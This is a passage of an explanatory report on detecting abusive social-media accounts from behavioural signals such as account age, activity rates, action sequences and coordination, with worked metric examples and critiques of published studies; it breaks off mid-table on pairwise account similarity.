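# Detecting abusive users from their behaviour instead of their messages

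## Behavioural signals and how detectors are scored

Abuse detection means finding people who use an online service to harm others by harassing, cheating or spamming them. Social networks, messaging apps and forums all do it, mostly with software, because they carry far too much content for staff to read. The software can examine the words of messages, but it can also use behavioural signals, which are measurements of conduct such as how old an account is, how quickly it acts, whom it contacts and how those people respond.

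Abuse detection has historically examined posts one at a time, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). Its usual tool is the text classifier, a program that labels a message abusive or not from its words or characters. The words are often enough, but some messages can be recognised as abusive only from their context. *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing* (Schmidt and Wiegand, 2017) gives the example "Put on a wig and lipstick and be who you really are", which looks harmless until one learns that the recipient was a boy on a social media site for adolescents. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues, 2018) cites a tweet saying, in effect, that something should have happened long ago. It was a reply to a tweet about the Holocaust, and its author's profile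 carried white-supremacist imagery.

Asking whether an account is abusive is different from asking whether a message is. *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) defines abuse as an expression meant to denigrate or offend a person or group. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), which describes a detector that runs at Facebook, defines an abusive account as any account that violates the network's written policies. A fake account that has never posted can meet Facebook's definition, even though it has no expression to judge. Bullying may also exist only across a series of messages. One Twitter dataset defines a bully as someone who repeatedly posts hostile messages on the same topic, so no single tweet can qualify. When Founta, Chatzakou and colleagues (2018) reused that dataset to classify tweets in *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for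 Abuse Detection*, they gave every tweet the label of the batch it came from, and warned that their scores were not directly comparable with the earlier scores for users.

### One account as a service stores it

Take an invented account, nine days old, on an invented social network. The company's databases hold roughly this:

| Kind of signal | What the service holds |
|---|---|
| Message text | The wording of 1,140 messages, many of them close to "saw your photos, add me on the other app" |
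| Account record | Username kestrel_40718; created nine days ago; default picture; no biography |
| Activity log | 612 friend requests and 1,140 messages, each with its time; median gap between actions 11 seconds |
| Social graph | 31 friends, 19 of whom also joined within the past fortnight |
| Responses of others | 31 requests accepted, 581 refused or ignored; 44 blocks; 6 user reports |

Katyal's *Account-history features for social bot detection* (2026) uses records from 2,432 Twitter accounts. Each record contains the account's names, biography, location, creation time, counts of followers, posts and likes, one sample post, and a few flags such as "still uses the default picture".

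The social graph is a network whose points are accounts and whose links are friendships, follows, reposts or replies. A feature is a number that goes into a detector. Xu and colleagues separate "direct" features, which depend on one account alone (such as its age), from features that summarise the accounts linked to it, such as the average age of its friends. Responses of others have their own row because the account's owner does not produce them. Facebook (2020) reported that other accounts react differently to fake accounts than to ordinary ones.

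The rows overlap slightly. For example, an accepted friend request is an action in the log, a link in the graph and a response from another user.

### What counts as behavioural

The border between text and everything else is harder to draw than the table suggests. Researchers use the name meta-features, or meta-information, for information about a message or its author as opposed to the message's words. Yet Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, notes that content and metadata "are not stable categories": a picture sent in a message is content, and the same picture as a user's avatar is metadata. (Her own term, content-oblivious, draws the line elsewhere, at whether the service needs to be able to read messages at will.)

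Some signals classed as behaviour or metadata are drawn from text. Katyal classes the length of a username, its share of digits and the randomness of its characters as behaviour. Founta and colleagues include in their metadata the number of words in capitals, the emotions a tweet expresses and a score for its offensiveness, all derived from the wording. Schmidt and Wiegand cite, under meta-information, a detector that counts the swear words in a user's past messages.

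The rest of this report uses a stricter definition, under which a signal is behavioural only if rewording the account's messages cannot change it. Rewording means changing the words or spelling without changing what readers understand. The digits in kestrel_40718 qualify because editing a message doesn't change them. The offensiveness score doesn't qualify, and neither does the count of past swear words, which drops once the user starts writing them with asterisks.

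*Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) covers a detector that sorts users by the share of their earlier comments that were abusive. Whether that share is a behavioural signal depends on who judged the comments. New spellings will change it if the judge was a text classifier, but mostly won't if human moderators decided. Blocks and reports can also depend on wording, because people react to what they read, but a victim who understands a disguised insult can still block its author. If rewording removes the insult altogether, the blocks may well stop, but the abuse will have stopped too.

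### Signals that do not transfer

"Abuse" covers several things that have little in common as conduct:

- hate speech, which attacks people for their race, religion or another such trait;
- harassment of individuals;
- spam and fake accounts;
- coordinated manipulation, in which many accounts act together to push a message or mob a target;
- the sexual exploitation of children.

A signal that works for one can be useless for another. Early bot detection, as *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) recounts, relied on patterns such as a short account life and a high ratio of accounts followed to followers. Hateful users share some of this. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their accounts were newer than other people's and that they followed more people per day. In the network of retweets, though, the resemblance ends. Spam accounts rarely get retweeted,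 whereas the median hateful user was more central than the median ordinary one. Hateful users also put fewer hashtags and web links into their tweets than ordinary users did, and earlier work had used both counts to catch spammers. (Both counts come from message text, so they fail the test above, but the warning about transfer applies all the same.)

Account features may help little in detecting abusive replies. *Context Matters* (2025), a study of abuse in Twitter conversations, found that they contributed only marginally compared with content features.

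Child exploitation is the hardest case. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) describes a new account that contacts many apparent children and is often rejected. Levy and Robinson write as technical directors in British cyber security and signals intelligence, though not on behalf of the government. They say the account's behaviour may be the start of grooming, but "equally it could be spam." The invented account above also fits that description, except perhaps for the ages of the people it contacted. A service willing to close such accounts quickly may not need to know which it is, but a police force does. A child who sends an explicit image to an offender produces a much weaker signal. Levy and Robinson split online child abuse into seven patterns and judge that AI working from metadata alone is severely limited in most of them, with the viral sharing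 of images as a possible exception.

Xu and colleagues handle this variety by treating each type of abuse as its own task. Their system gives every account separate scores for being fake, compromised (taken over by an attacker), spamming or scamming. They also assume that an account guilty of one is more likely to be guilty of another, so the tasks share a first stage of training. Their work covers only these four categories, so it doesn't show how far the assumption extends, for instance from scams to hate speech.

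### Training, and where the labels come from

Nearly all these detectors are supervised, meaning that a program builds them from labelled examples. Researchers gather accounts whose status, abusive or not, they know or think they know; this status is the label. They turn each account into a row of numbers, and a program adjusts a formula until it gives high scores to the accounts labelled abusive and low scores to the rest. The formula can then score new accounts, and the operator chooses the score above which to flag them.

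A formula can memorise the accounts it was fitted on, so it has to be tested on others. Katyal computed 24 behavioural numbers per account and split the accounts into five parts. He fitted his models on four parts and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each part had served as the test. His main model was a random forest, which pools the outputs of 300 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions.

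The formula gives weight to any feature that separates the two groups, whether or not the feature is sensible. Xu and colleagues report that an experimental spam detector at Facebook had "posted a web link" among its features. Spammers post more links than other people, so this feature came to dominate, and the detector flagged almost everyone who posted a link.

Much depends on the labels, and the most careful ones come from people. Ribeiro and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge 4,972 Twitter users, and the workers marked 544 as hateful. Three workers judged each user, or up to five if they disagreed. They saw whole profiles instead of single tweets, and they read the tweets as part of this. A detector that needs no text once it is running may therefore still depend on labels from people who read text.

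People also disagree about which messages are abusive. Mishra and colleagues report 93% agreement between annotators on a set of cyberbullying messages, where the attacks are direct and explicit. At the low end, they describe two sets of tweets labelled for racism and sexism. Agreement between the labels on the 2,876 tweets in both sets was 14%, on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect.

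Human review is expensive, so services supplement it with approximate labels. The version of Facebook's detector that Xu and colleagues evaluated used 240,000 labels from human reviewers and more than 30 million approximate ones. Over half of the approximate labels for abuse came from automatic rules, such as one against sending friend requests too quickly. About a tenth came from waves of attack that staff had recognised, and others came from user reports, which are noisy. Reviewers checked a sample of the approximate labels and found 90 to 95% of them correct. When a reviewer upholds an appeal, the account also goes back into the training data, labelled as a false alarm.

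If a rule about fast friend requests produced the labels, and request speed is one of the features, the detector may only relearn the rule. Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish (2026), in *FISSION*, note more generally that labels from such shortcuts can carry artefacts of how they were collected, and that reliable labels are scarce and go out of date. To address this, they split each account's history into several artificial accounts and train a model to find patterns that recur across the pieces. On one standard bot dataset, using 5% of the labels then gave results within 1% of those from the full set.

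Suspensions are the easiest label for an outside researcher to get, but they are a poor guide to who is abusive. Of the 544 users whom annotators had marked as hateful, Twitter had suspended only 96 (17.64%) by mid-January 2018, and most of its suspensions were for spam. In training data labelled by suspension, the other 448 would have been examples of acceptable conduct.

Language models are a newer source of labels, and they have their own biases. Kath and colleagues cite work in which some models marked too few messages as abusive, while others, tuned for safety, marked too many. These models, including Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, are several generations old, so the direction of the error may have changed, but labels from newer models still need to be checked for bias.

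### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, 200 of them abusive, and runs a detector over all of them. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive: 150 / 250 = 0.60. Recall is the share of abusive accounts that the detector flags: 150 / 200 = 0.75. Accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector classifies correctly, is 98.5%, only slightly higher than the 98% it would score by never flagging anyone.

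F1 folds precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.02 gets an F1 of about 0.04, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.51.

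Unlike these three figures, AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen abusive account a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. With 200 abusive and 9,800 ordinary accounts there are 1,960,000 such pairs, and AUC is the share of them in the right order, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5. The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the share of abusive accounts caught against the share of ordinary accounts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.

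Both axes of that curve are shares within a group, so AUC doesn't depend on how rare abuse is, but precision does. If the invented detector were run on 200 abusive and only 200 ordinary accounts, it would flag about 2 of the ordinary ones instead of 100, and its precision would rise from 0.60 to 0.99 with no change to the detector. This matters for reading published results because research datasets often contain a much larger share of abusers than a real service does. In Katyal's data, 43% of the accounts were bots, and the behavioural random forest had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.89. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans. With the same error rates on a service where 2% of accounts were bots, only about one flagged account in four would be a bot.

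Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of ROC curves, and prefer to measure recall with precision fixed at 0.95. Two versions of their detector had nearly equal AUCs, 0.89 and 0.90, but at that precision one caught 22% of the abusive accounts and the other 50%. Both percentages come from accounts that had already slipped past Facebook's earlier defences. On a random sample of all accounts, including easy cases, the better version caught 98% of the abusive ones.

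## Account records and activity levels

The simplest behavioural detectors represent each account as one row of numbers: its age, how much it posts, how many accounts it follows and how many follow it, how complete its profile is, how often its owner logs in, and how many people have reported it.

Raw counts are poor entries in the row of numbers describing an account, because most of them grow with time. An account that has sent 612 friend requests may have taken nine days or five years to do so. Designers therefore use rates and ratios. Dividing posts by the account's age in days gives a daily rate, and dividing accounts followed by followers gives a ratio that is high for someone who follows thousands of people but has few followers. Counting reports per hundred messages keeps a talkative user from looking worse than a quiet one just for sending more messages. Age usually stays in the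 row as a separate entry, because an account that made ten posts on its first and only day has the same daily rate as one that has made 36,500 in ten years. Rates are also very unevenly distributed, with a few accounts acting thousands of times a day. Taking the logarithm helps, because a rise from 1 to 10 a day then counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100.

### From a row of numbers to a probability

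Logistic regression is about the plainest way to turn the row into a probability. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a total z, and squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the weights that make the known labels most probable. The example below uses invented weights and the same invented account as before, kestrel_40718.

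| Input | Record | Value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | | −1.00 |
| Age, as log10(1 + days) | 9 days | 1.00 | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| Friend requests, as log10(1 + requests per day) | 612 in 9 days, or 68 a day | 1.84 | +1.5 | +2.76 |
| Share of requests accepted | 31 of 612 | 0.05 | −2.0 | −0.10 |
| Profile items missing | picture, biography | 2 | +0.3 | +0.60 |
| User reports, as log10(1 + reports) | 6 | 0.85 | +1.5 | +1.27 |
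| Total | | | | 2.53 |

For kestrel_40718, z is 2.53, so p is 0.93. If nobody had reported the account yet, p would still be 0.78, mostly because of its request rate. If the same counts had built up over five years, the request rate would be 0.34 a day and p would be 0.09. A student who joined nine days ago and sent 90 requests, 63 of them accepted, and who has a picture but no biography and no reports, gets a p of 0.18.

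Each weight acts on the odds of abuse, so a missing profile item multiplies them by e^0.3, or about 1.35, regardless of the account's other features. This makes the formula easy to read but rigid. A recruiter may send 68 requests a day and have most of them accepted. Ideally the detector would ignore the request rate in that case, but a plain logistic regression can only add the contributions of the request rate and the acceptance rate. A decision tree can split on the request rate first and then on the acceptance rate, which is one reason most of the studies below use forests or other combinations of trees.

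### Bullies and aggressors on Twitter

Chatzakou, Leontiadis and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media*, tried to identify abusive people among 1,303 Twitter users. The tweets, from June to August 2016, included a random sample and others related to Gamergate, a controversy over video games and sexism that became a harassment campaign, chiefly against women. Crowd workers read a batch of each user's tweets and labelled 58 users as bullies, 43 as aggressors, 415 as spammers and 787 as normal. Users counted as aggressors if they posted at least one tweet meant to hurt someone, and as bullies if they did so repeatedly.

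The researchers computed 38 features from the accounts, their tweets and their follower networks, then dropped those that did not separate the groups. They dropped the default picture, location and profile description, although detectors of fake accounts often use such features. They also dropped the scores for hate words and swear words, because bullies and aggressors used only slightly more of them than other people and the difference was not significant.

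Chatzakou and colleagues ranked the surviving features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about a user's group. With spammers removed and bullies and aggressors merged into one "offensive" group, account age had the largest share of the gain among the top twelve features (16.5%), followed by the time between posts (12.2%), the number of accounts followed (12.1%), membership of topical lists (11.8%) and the ratio of followers to accounts followed (10.0%). Five of the twelve came from message text, such as the number of hashtags and the average word length, and together they made up 20.6%. When the ranking used all four original groups, the text features made up 19.1%.

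Behavioural features provided roughly four-fifths of the measured information. Their share of the detector's performance may differ, because information gain is calculated for each feature separately. The number of accounts followed, the number of followers and the ratio of the two contain largely the same information, but each is counted in full.

The random forest's scores for each group were uneven:

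| Group (all four present) | Users | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 58 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Aggressor | 43 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Spammer | 415 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Normal | 787 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

When spammers were excluded, precision for bullies rose to 0.60 and recall to 0.64, while recall for aggressors hardly changed. With spammers included, the forest classified 41% of aggressors as normal users and 26% as spammers, perhaps because a person can post one vicious tweet from an otherwise unremarkable account. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, identified 90% of the bullies, but fewer than 7% of the users it labelled as bullies were bullies.

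The abstract's figure of over 90% accuracy fits the easier task of separating offensive from normal users. In that test, 787 of the 888 people were normal, so a program that called everybody normal would already be right 89% of the time.

A second worry is that some 95% of the bullies and aggressors came from the Gamergate tweets. *Hate is not Binary*, a companion study by Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues, had compared Gamergate participants with random Twitter users. The participants' accounts were older (983 days on average, against 834) and had posted much more (a median of 48,587 posts, against 9,429). If the normal users came mostly from the random sample, a detector could gain a good deal by using account age and post counts to recognise Gamergate participants, abusive or not.

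### Who was suspended and who left

Chatzakou and colleagues went back to the labelled accounts three times to see what had become of them.

| Label | Suspended, Nov 2016 | Suspended, Dec 2017 | Suspended, Sept 2018 | Deleted by owner, Sept 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0% | 7% | 55% | 40% |
| Aggressor | 14% | 23% | 51% | 23% |
| Spammer | 21% | 37% | 39% | 12% |
| Normal | 8% | 15% | 22% | 9% |

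In November 2016, Twitter had suspended none of the 58 bullies and 8% of the normal users. Less than two years later, only three of the bullies were still active. The researchers attribute this to tougher enforcement by Twitter. They also suspect that some bullies deleted their accounts to avoid suspension, since owners could restore deleted accounts later.

In a larger sample, suspended accounts were younger than deleted ones, yet had more followers and had posted more. The researchers then trained a forest to predict the status of the 1,303 labelled users, and it found 82% of the suspended accounts and 87% of the deleted ones. Account age was again the top feature. Only one of the twelve best came from message text, the number of links, with 2.6% of the gain. (These scores look a bit too good. Weighting the recall for each status by the September 2018 counts gives an overall recall of about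 93%, and the paper reports 97.7%.)

*Hate is not Binary* separates text from behaviour more cleanly, with one forest trained on each. The text forest used sentiment, six emotions, hateful words, capitals and emoticons. The activity forest used age, posts, lists, followers, accounts followed and mentions of other users, and only the mentions come from messages. Among 28,000 random users, the activity forest detected suspended accounts with an AUC of 0.94, a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.72. The text forest's figures were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.60. Among 5,000 Gamergate users, the activity forest again had the higher AUC, at 0.93 against 0.87.

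This is decent evidence that activity records predict suspension better than the emotional tone of tweets. It is weaker evidence about harassment, because Twitter was suspending accounts mostly for spam. Counting angry words is also a poor substitute for a proper text classifier.

The study's best-known finding, which suggested that Twitter was lenient with Gamergate users, is doubtful. A month after the tweets were collected, Twitter had suspended 9% of Gamergate users and 20% of random users, but the 2018 check found rates of 11.3% and 8.4%. Unless Twitter had reinstated many accounts, the random users' rate could not have fallen that far within the same group, so the two samples must differ, perhaps in how much spam they contained. Neither comparison is therefore strong evidence of how Twitter treated Gamergate users.

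### Joining account records to text

Founta and colleagues reused the labelled Gamergate-era users, excluding the spammers, to test what account data add to a text classifier. Their neural network has two branches. The text branch turns each word of a tweet into 200 numbers that represent its meaning, processes the words in order, and outputs 128 numbers that summarise the tweet. The metadata branch passes the account data through layers that narrow from 512 units to 32, then widens the result to 128 numbers. A final layer combines the two outputs and gives a probability for each class.

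Training both branches at once was less effective because the metadata branch needed only 7 to 12 passes through the data, while the text branch needed 25 to 40. By the time the text branch had learned enough, the metadata branch was starting to memorise the examples. The researchers therefore alternated between them, adjusting one branch on one batch of examples and the other on the next, which raised AUC from 0.94 to 0.96.

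They then ran the network with different inputs:

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network position only | 0.641 |
| Account record only | 0.806 |
| Account record and network position | 0.915 |
| Text only | 0.915 |
| Text and account record | 0.938 |
| Text, account record and network position | 0.955 |
| All of these plus tweet metadata | 0.961 |

Tweet metadata, such as hashtag counts and sentiment scores, comes from the wording of tweets. With this metadata excluded, behaviour alone did exactly as well as text alone. Adding behaviour to text cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 8.5% to 4.5%, which shows that the two made different mistakes.

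The account-record scores may greatly overstate how well the network would classify new users. Each tweet carried its author's label, and the 891 users had about seven tweets each. Founta and colleagues tested on held-out tweets but do not mention holding out whole users. If one person's tweets were in both the training and test sets, the network could have learned that an account with exactly 2,317 followers and 48 lists (to invent an example) is a bully, and then recognised that account in the test.

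Results on the other datasets help only a little. On tweets labelled for racism and sexism, metadata alone scored 0.91 and text alone 0.93, but the dataset averaged 13 tweets per author, so the model may again have recognised individual authors. A dataset labelled for hate speech had no account data, and metadata drawn from the tweets themselves scored 0.75, against 0.91 for text. In a sarcasm dataset, metadata scored 0.96 and text 0.81. That dataset had almost as many authors as tweets, which rules out recognition of individuals, but sarcasm isn't abuse, and some of the metadata came from the tweets' wording.

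The labelled accounts in these Twitter studies date from 2016 or earlier, and newer work does not directly test whether account age and follower counts still distinguish bullies, as they seemed to in 2016. Katyal's 2026 study found account history useful against bots, while *Context Matters* (2025) found that account features added little to the detection of abusive replies. Neither tried to separate harassers' accounts from ordinary ones.

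### Predicting bans from comment sections

An account's activity level can be such a strong signal that it hides all the others. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015) addressed this problem in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other websites, gave them complete records for CNN, Breitbart and the gaming site IGN from March 2012 to August 2013, covering 1.7 million users and nearly 40 million posts. They used permanent bans by the sites' moderators as labels. On CNN, a typical user who was later banned wrote 264 posts, while an average user wrote 22.

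A detector could do quite well on such data by flagging everyone who comments a lot. To prevent this, the researchers paired each banned user with a never-banned user who had written a similar number of posts at a similar daily rate. They also left out anyone who had posted links, to exclude spammers. Any remaining differences within a pair must come from how the two users behaved or what they wrote.

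The differences that remained were real but small. Banned users received more replies and wrote more posts in each thread they joined, both by at least 0.16 standard deviations on every site. Their posts resembled the rest of the thread less, by 0.20 to 0.30, and they swore more, by at least 0.05. None of these differences would identify a banned user on its own. On this evidence, behaviour and wording separated the two groups about equally well, though off-topic writing did so slightly better than the other measures.

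A classifier predicted which users would be banned with an AUC above 0.80, using only their first 5 to 10 posts. It combined the text of the posts, the user's activity, other users' responses and moderators' actions. The typical banned CNN user writes less than 4% of their posts in that period. The classifier also worked well on sites it was not trained on.

Some of this predictive power is circular, though. Moderators both delete posts and ban users, so a classifier that counts early deletions is partly predicting moderators' decisions from their earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues found that moderators deleted a growing share of a future-banned user's posts over time, even after allowing for the quality of the posts. If this reflects bias against those users, a detector trained on deletions would reproduce it. Deletions pass the rewording test as long as moderators understand what they read,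 but they are available only where someone is already moderating.

Outsiders cannot see most of those moderation records. *TrollSpot*, by Li, Gharibshah and colleagues, does not use them. It draws on 7 million Disqus comments from November 2015 to July 2016, with 73 features computed for each user. Twenty-four features were linguistic, and the other 49 described when users commented, how long they stayed with an article and which other users they repeatedly encountered there. A random forest using all 73 features reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for a version of Cheng and colleagues' method limited to publicly available features. The 0.90 does not measure how well the 49 non-linguistic features would work alone.

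I would not read the gap between 0.90 and 0.72 as pure progress.

Each malicious user in this test had written at least 32 comments that other people had reported. The 200 benign users only had to have no reported comments, and Li and colleagues don't describe matching the two groups on activity. Some of the forest's success may therefore come from telling heavy commenters from light ones, a shortcut that Cheng and colleagues' pairing had ruled out.

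### Sorting complaints in an online game

Account records may be most useful where someone has already complained. *Automatic classification of player complaints in social games* (Balcı and Salah, 2017) examines an online version of Okey, a Turkish tile game in which four players can chat as they play. Over six months, about 100,000 people played 800,000 games and filed about 5,000 complaints. The study used 907 complaints of abuse in which the accuser and suspect had chatted. Moderators read the logs and upheld 398 (44%). The rest included mistakes, revenge by players who had just lost, and complaints from abusers who reported their victims before the victims could report them.

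A boosted ensemble of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, classified each complaint as genuine or not using 43 numbers. Nineteen described the suspect, including games played, wins, games abandoned, days logged in, friend requests and purchases. Another nineteen gave the same measures for the accuser, and the other five counted the chat lines and words exchanged at the last three tables the two had shared.

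| Result on held-out complaints | Suspect's record only | All 43 features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 79.2% |
| Genuine complaints recognised | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| False complaints recognised | 76.2% | 85.4% |

Rejecting every complaint would have been correct 56% of the time. Using the suspect's record alone raises accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and adding the accuser's record and the chat counts raises it by about 9 more.

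Most of this data is behavioural, but the most important feature depends on wording: the number of times the game's filter had stopped the suspect from using foul language. This count made up 8.7% of the total contribution and would drop if the suspect learned to avoid the filter by changing spellings. Word counts, which rewording can also change, added about 13%. The second most important feature was the suspect's gender, which is neither wording nor conduct, followed by the number of games the suspect had played.

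The same researchers had earlier tried to classify players instead of complaints. *Automatic analysis and identification of verbal aggression and abusive behaviors* (2015) reports a precision of up to 85%, with a threshold that the operator could raise to reduce false alarms. Past a threshold of 60%, precision hardly improved while recall fell sharply. When Balcı and Salah applied this older method to the 907 complaints, its accuracy was only 62.6%. Judging whether a particular complaint is true is harder than judging whether a player is abusive, because abusive players can also be falsely accused.

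Founta and colleagues also tested their two-branch network on a million matches from a game in which juries of players had voted to punish or pardon someone. The metadata included the player's performance, the result of the match, and the number and type of reports. Using both text and metadata, the network reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an earlier detector on the same data.

In Okey, the moderator makes the final decision, and the classifier ranks the complaints so that those most likely to be valid come first. It is fairly well suited to this, since its accuracy rose to 85.3% on the complaints that moderators had rated most severe.

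## Timing, sequences of actions and accounts that act together

Totals and rates leave out the order of events. Suppose two users each send 60 friend requests and 60 messages in a week. After each request, the first user waits for an answer and then chats for a while. The second sends all 60 requests within ten minutes, then one message to each person, and never contacts any of them again. A detector that works from weekly totals gives both users the same score, although a person reading their logs could tell them apart.

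### Scoring the log itself

TIES, short for Temporal Interaction Embeddings, is a Facebook program that takes the log as its input. Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2019), in *TIES*, describe each entry as a source, a target and an action. The source is the account or post under inspection, and the target is whatever account, post or page it dealt with. A stretch of the log of kestrel_40718, the invented account from earlier, might look like this:

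| Source | Target | Action | Seconds since previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| kestrel_40718 | account 1 | sends friend request | 11 |
| kestrel_40718 | account 2 | sends friend request | 10 |
| kestrel_40718 | account 1 | receives acceptance | 4 |
| kestrel_40718 | account 1 | sends message | 2 |
| kestrel_40718 | account 1 | receives block | 95 |

The program turns each row into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network can process, by joining several shorter lists end to end. One list represents the kind of action. Training adjusts its numbers from random starting values, so the same action can have different numbers in different detectors. Two more lists are node embeddings, which summarise the positions of the source and the target in the social graph. The embedding also includes the time since the previous action.

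An encoder then compresses the whole sequence into a single list of numbers. The researchers tried three types of encoder. A recurrent network goes through the rows in order and updates a running summary after each one. A convolutional network processes five neighbouring rows at a time. A DeepSet processes each row and then adds the results together, so the order of the rows makes no difference. An attention layer gives more weight to the rows that matter most for the task. The model then outputs the probability that the source is, for instance, a fake account.

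Noorshams and colleagues compared TIES with other Facebook detectors on three tasks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1, and published only the differences:

| Task | Comparison detector | Recurrent TIES alone | DeepSet TIES alone | Comparison detector plus recurrent TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation posts | Text and images of the post | −0.099 | −0.115 | +0.047 |
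| Fake accounts | Over 1,000 hand-made features | −0.052 | −0.086 | +0.011 |
| Advertisers who did not pay | Hand-made features | −0.067 | −0.114 | +0.007 |

TIES alone did worse than the other detector in every comparison, but adding its score to the other detector's improved the results each time. The gain was largest for misinformation, where the other detector had no behavioural data. The gain on fake accounts looks tiny, but it was several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. Without the absolute scores, it is unclear how many of the remaining fake accounts adding TIES would catch. *Leveraging online social interactions for enhancing integrity at Facebook* (Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner, 2020) reports that Facebook had put TIES features into production.

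Order seems to matter more for accounts than for posts. Switching to the DeepSet cost 0.034 on fake accounts, but for misinformation the loss was about as large as the variation between runs. (The DeepSet is also a simpler network, so order may not explain the whole loss.)

### Actions as letters

*Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) uses a much simpler code, called digital DNA. It records an account's tweets in the order they were posted, with an A for an ordinary tweet, a C for a reply and a T for a retweet. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016), which proposed the idea, says that up to 3,200 tweets per account were available.

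The method looks for the longest unbroken string that several accounts share. Take two invented accounts:

- AA**TTCATTTCA**T
- C**TTCATTTCA**AC

The longest string the two accounts share is nine letters long. For a larger group, a program finds the longest string that at least two accounts share, then at least three, and so on up to the whole group. The length can only stay the same or fall as the number of accounts rises. It falls almost at once among ordinary people, but among accounts that run on the same software it stays high until the number nears the size of the group. In a mixed group, the length stays high and then drops sharply, and the accounts that share the string just before the drop are the suspects. The method needs no labels, though labels can help to choose the cutoff.

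The test data included 991 automated accounts from the 2014 mayoral election in Rome, which a marketing firm had run for one of the losing candidates. The accounts used stolen photographs, had thousands of followers and posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted it within minutes. Another group of 464 accounts advertised products on Amazon. Cresci and colleagues mixed each group with an equal number of accounts belonging to people who had answered a question from the researchers.

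| Method | Precision and recall, election accounts | Precision and recall, Amazon accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA, no labels | 0.98 and 0.97 | 1.00 and 0.86 |
| Digital DNA, cut chosen with labels | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.98 and 0.96 |
| Earlier classifier, one account at a time | 0.56 and 0.17 | 0.73 and 0.41 |
| Earlier clustering method, mostly text features | 0.55 and 0.36 | 0.47 and 0.31 |
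| Earlier clustering method, seven features | 0.95 and 0.94 | 0.91 and 0.93 |

The classifier that judged accounts one by one missed 83% of the election accounts, because each one looked like a person. The text-heavy method also did badly, since the accounts were reposting things that real people had written. But a method with only seven features, drawn from retweets, hashtags, mentions and links, performed almost as well as digital DNA, so encoding actions as letters was not essential. The successful methods all compared accounts with one another by what they did.

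Half the accounts in these tests were bots, which makes any detector look better than it would if bots were rarer. The researchers also tested the method on groups of 5,000 accounts in which only 1% to 10% were bots, and it did worse the fewer bots there were. The labels are also less reliable for the Amazon advertisers, where the two annotators' agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.82 for the election accounts.

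Rewording a tweet doesn't turn it into a reply, so the A, C and T code passes the rewording test. Cresci and colleagues also tried codes based on whether a tweet contained links or hashtags. These codes fail the test, and they did slightly worse on the election accounts.

However, the code does not record what an account retweeted or when. Two strangers who only retweet, one about football and the other about knitting, both produce long rows of Ts and therefore match perfectly. Digital DNA thus finds accounts with the same habits, which may or may not be working together.

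### Scoring pairs of accounts

Most coordination detectors compare what accounts acted on, and often when they acted. They assume, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) spells out, that ordinary users show some individuality in what they do, so a group that shows none is suspicious.

The operator first chooses an action that two accounts should rarely share by chance, such as liking the same page within the same hour. A program links each account to the things it acted on, then uses those links to build a network of accounts only, where two accounts are linked more strongly the more actions they share. Removing the weak links leaves clusters of strongly linked accounts.

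A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared actions divided by the number of distinct actions in the two accounts' combined records:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = m / (a + b − m)

Here a and b are the numbers of actions by the two accounts, and m is the number that match. Suppose kestrel_40718 and another invented account, heron_55120, each liked five pages last week:

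| Page | kestrel_40718 | heron_55120 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | Monday 09:02 | Monday 09:40 | 38 minutes |
| Page 2 | Monday 09:05 | Monday 09:44 | 39 minutes |
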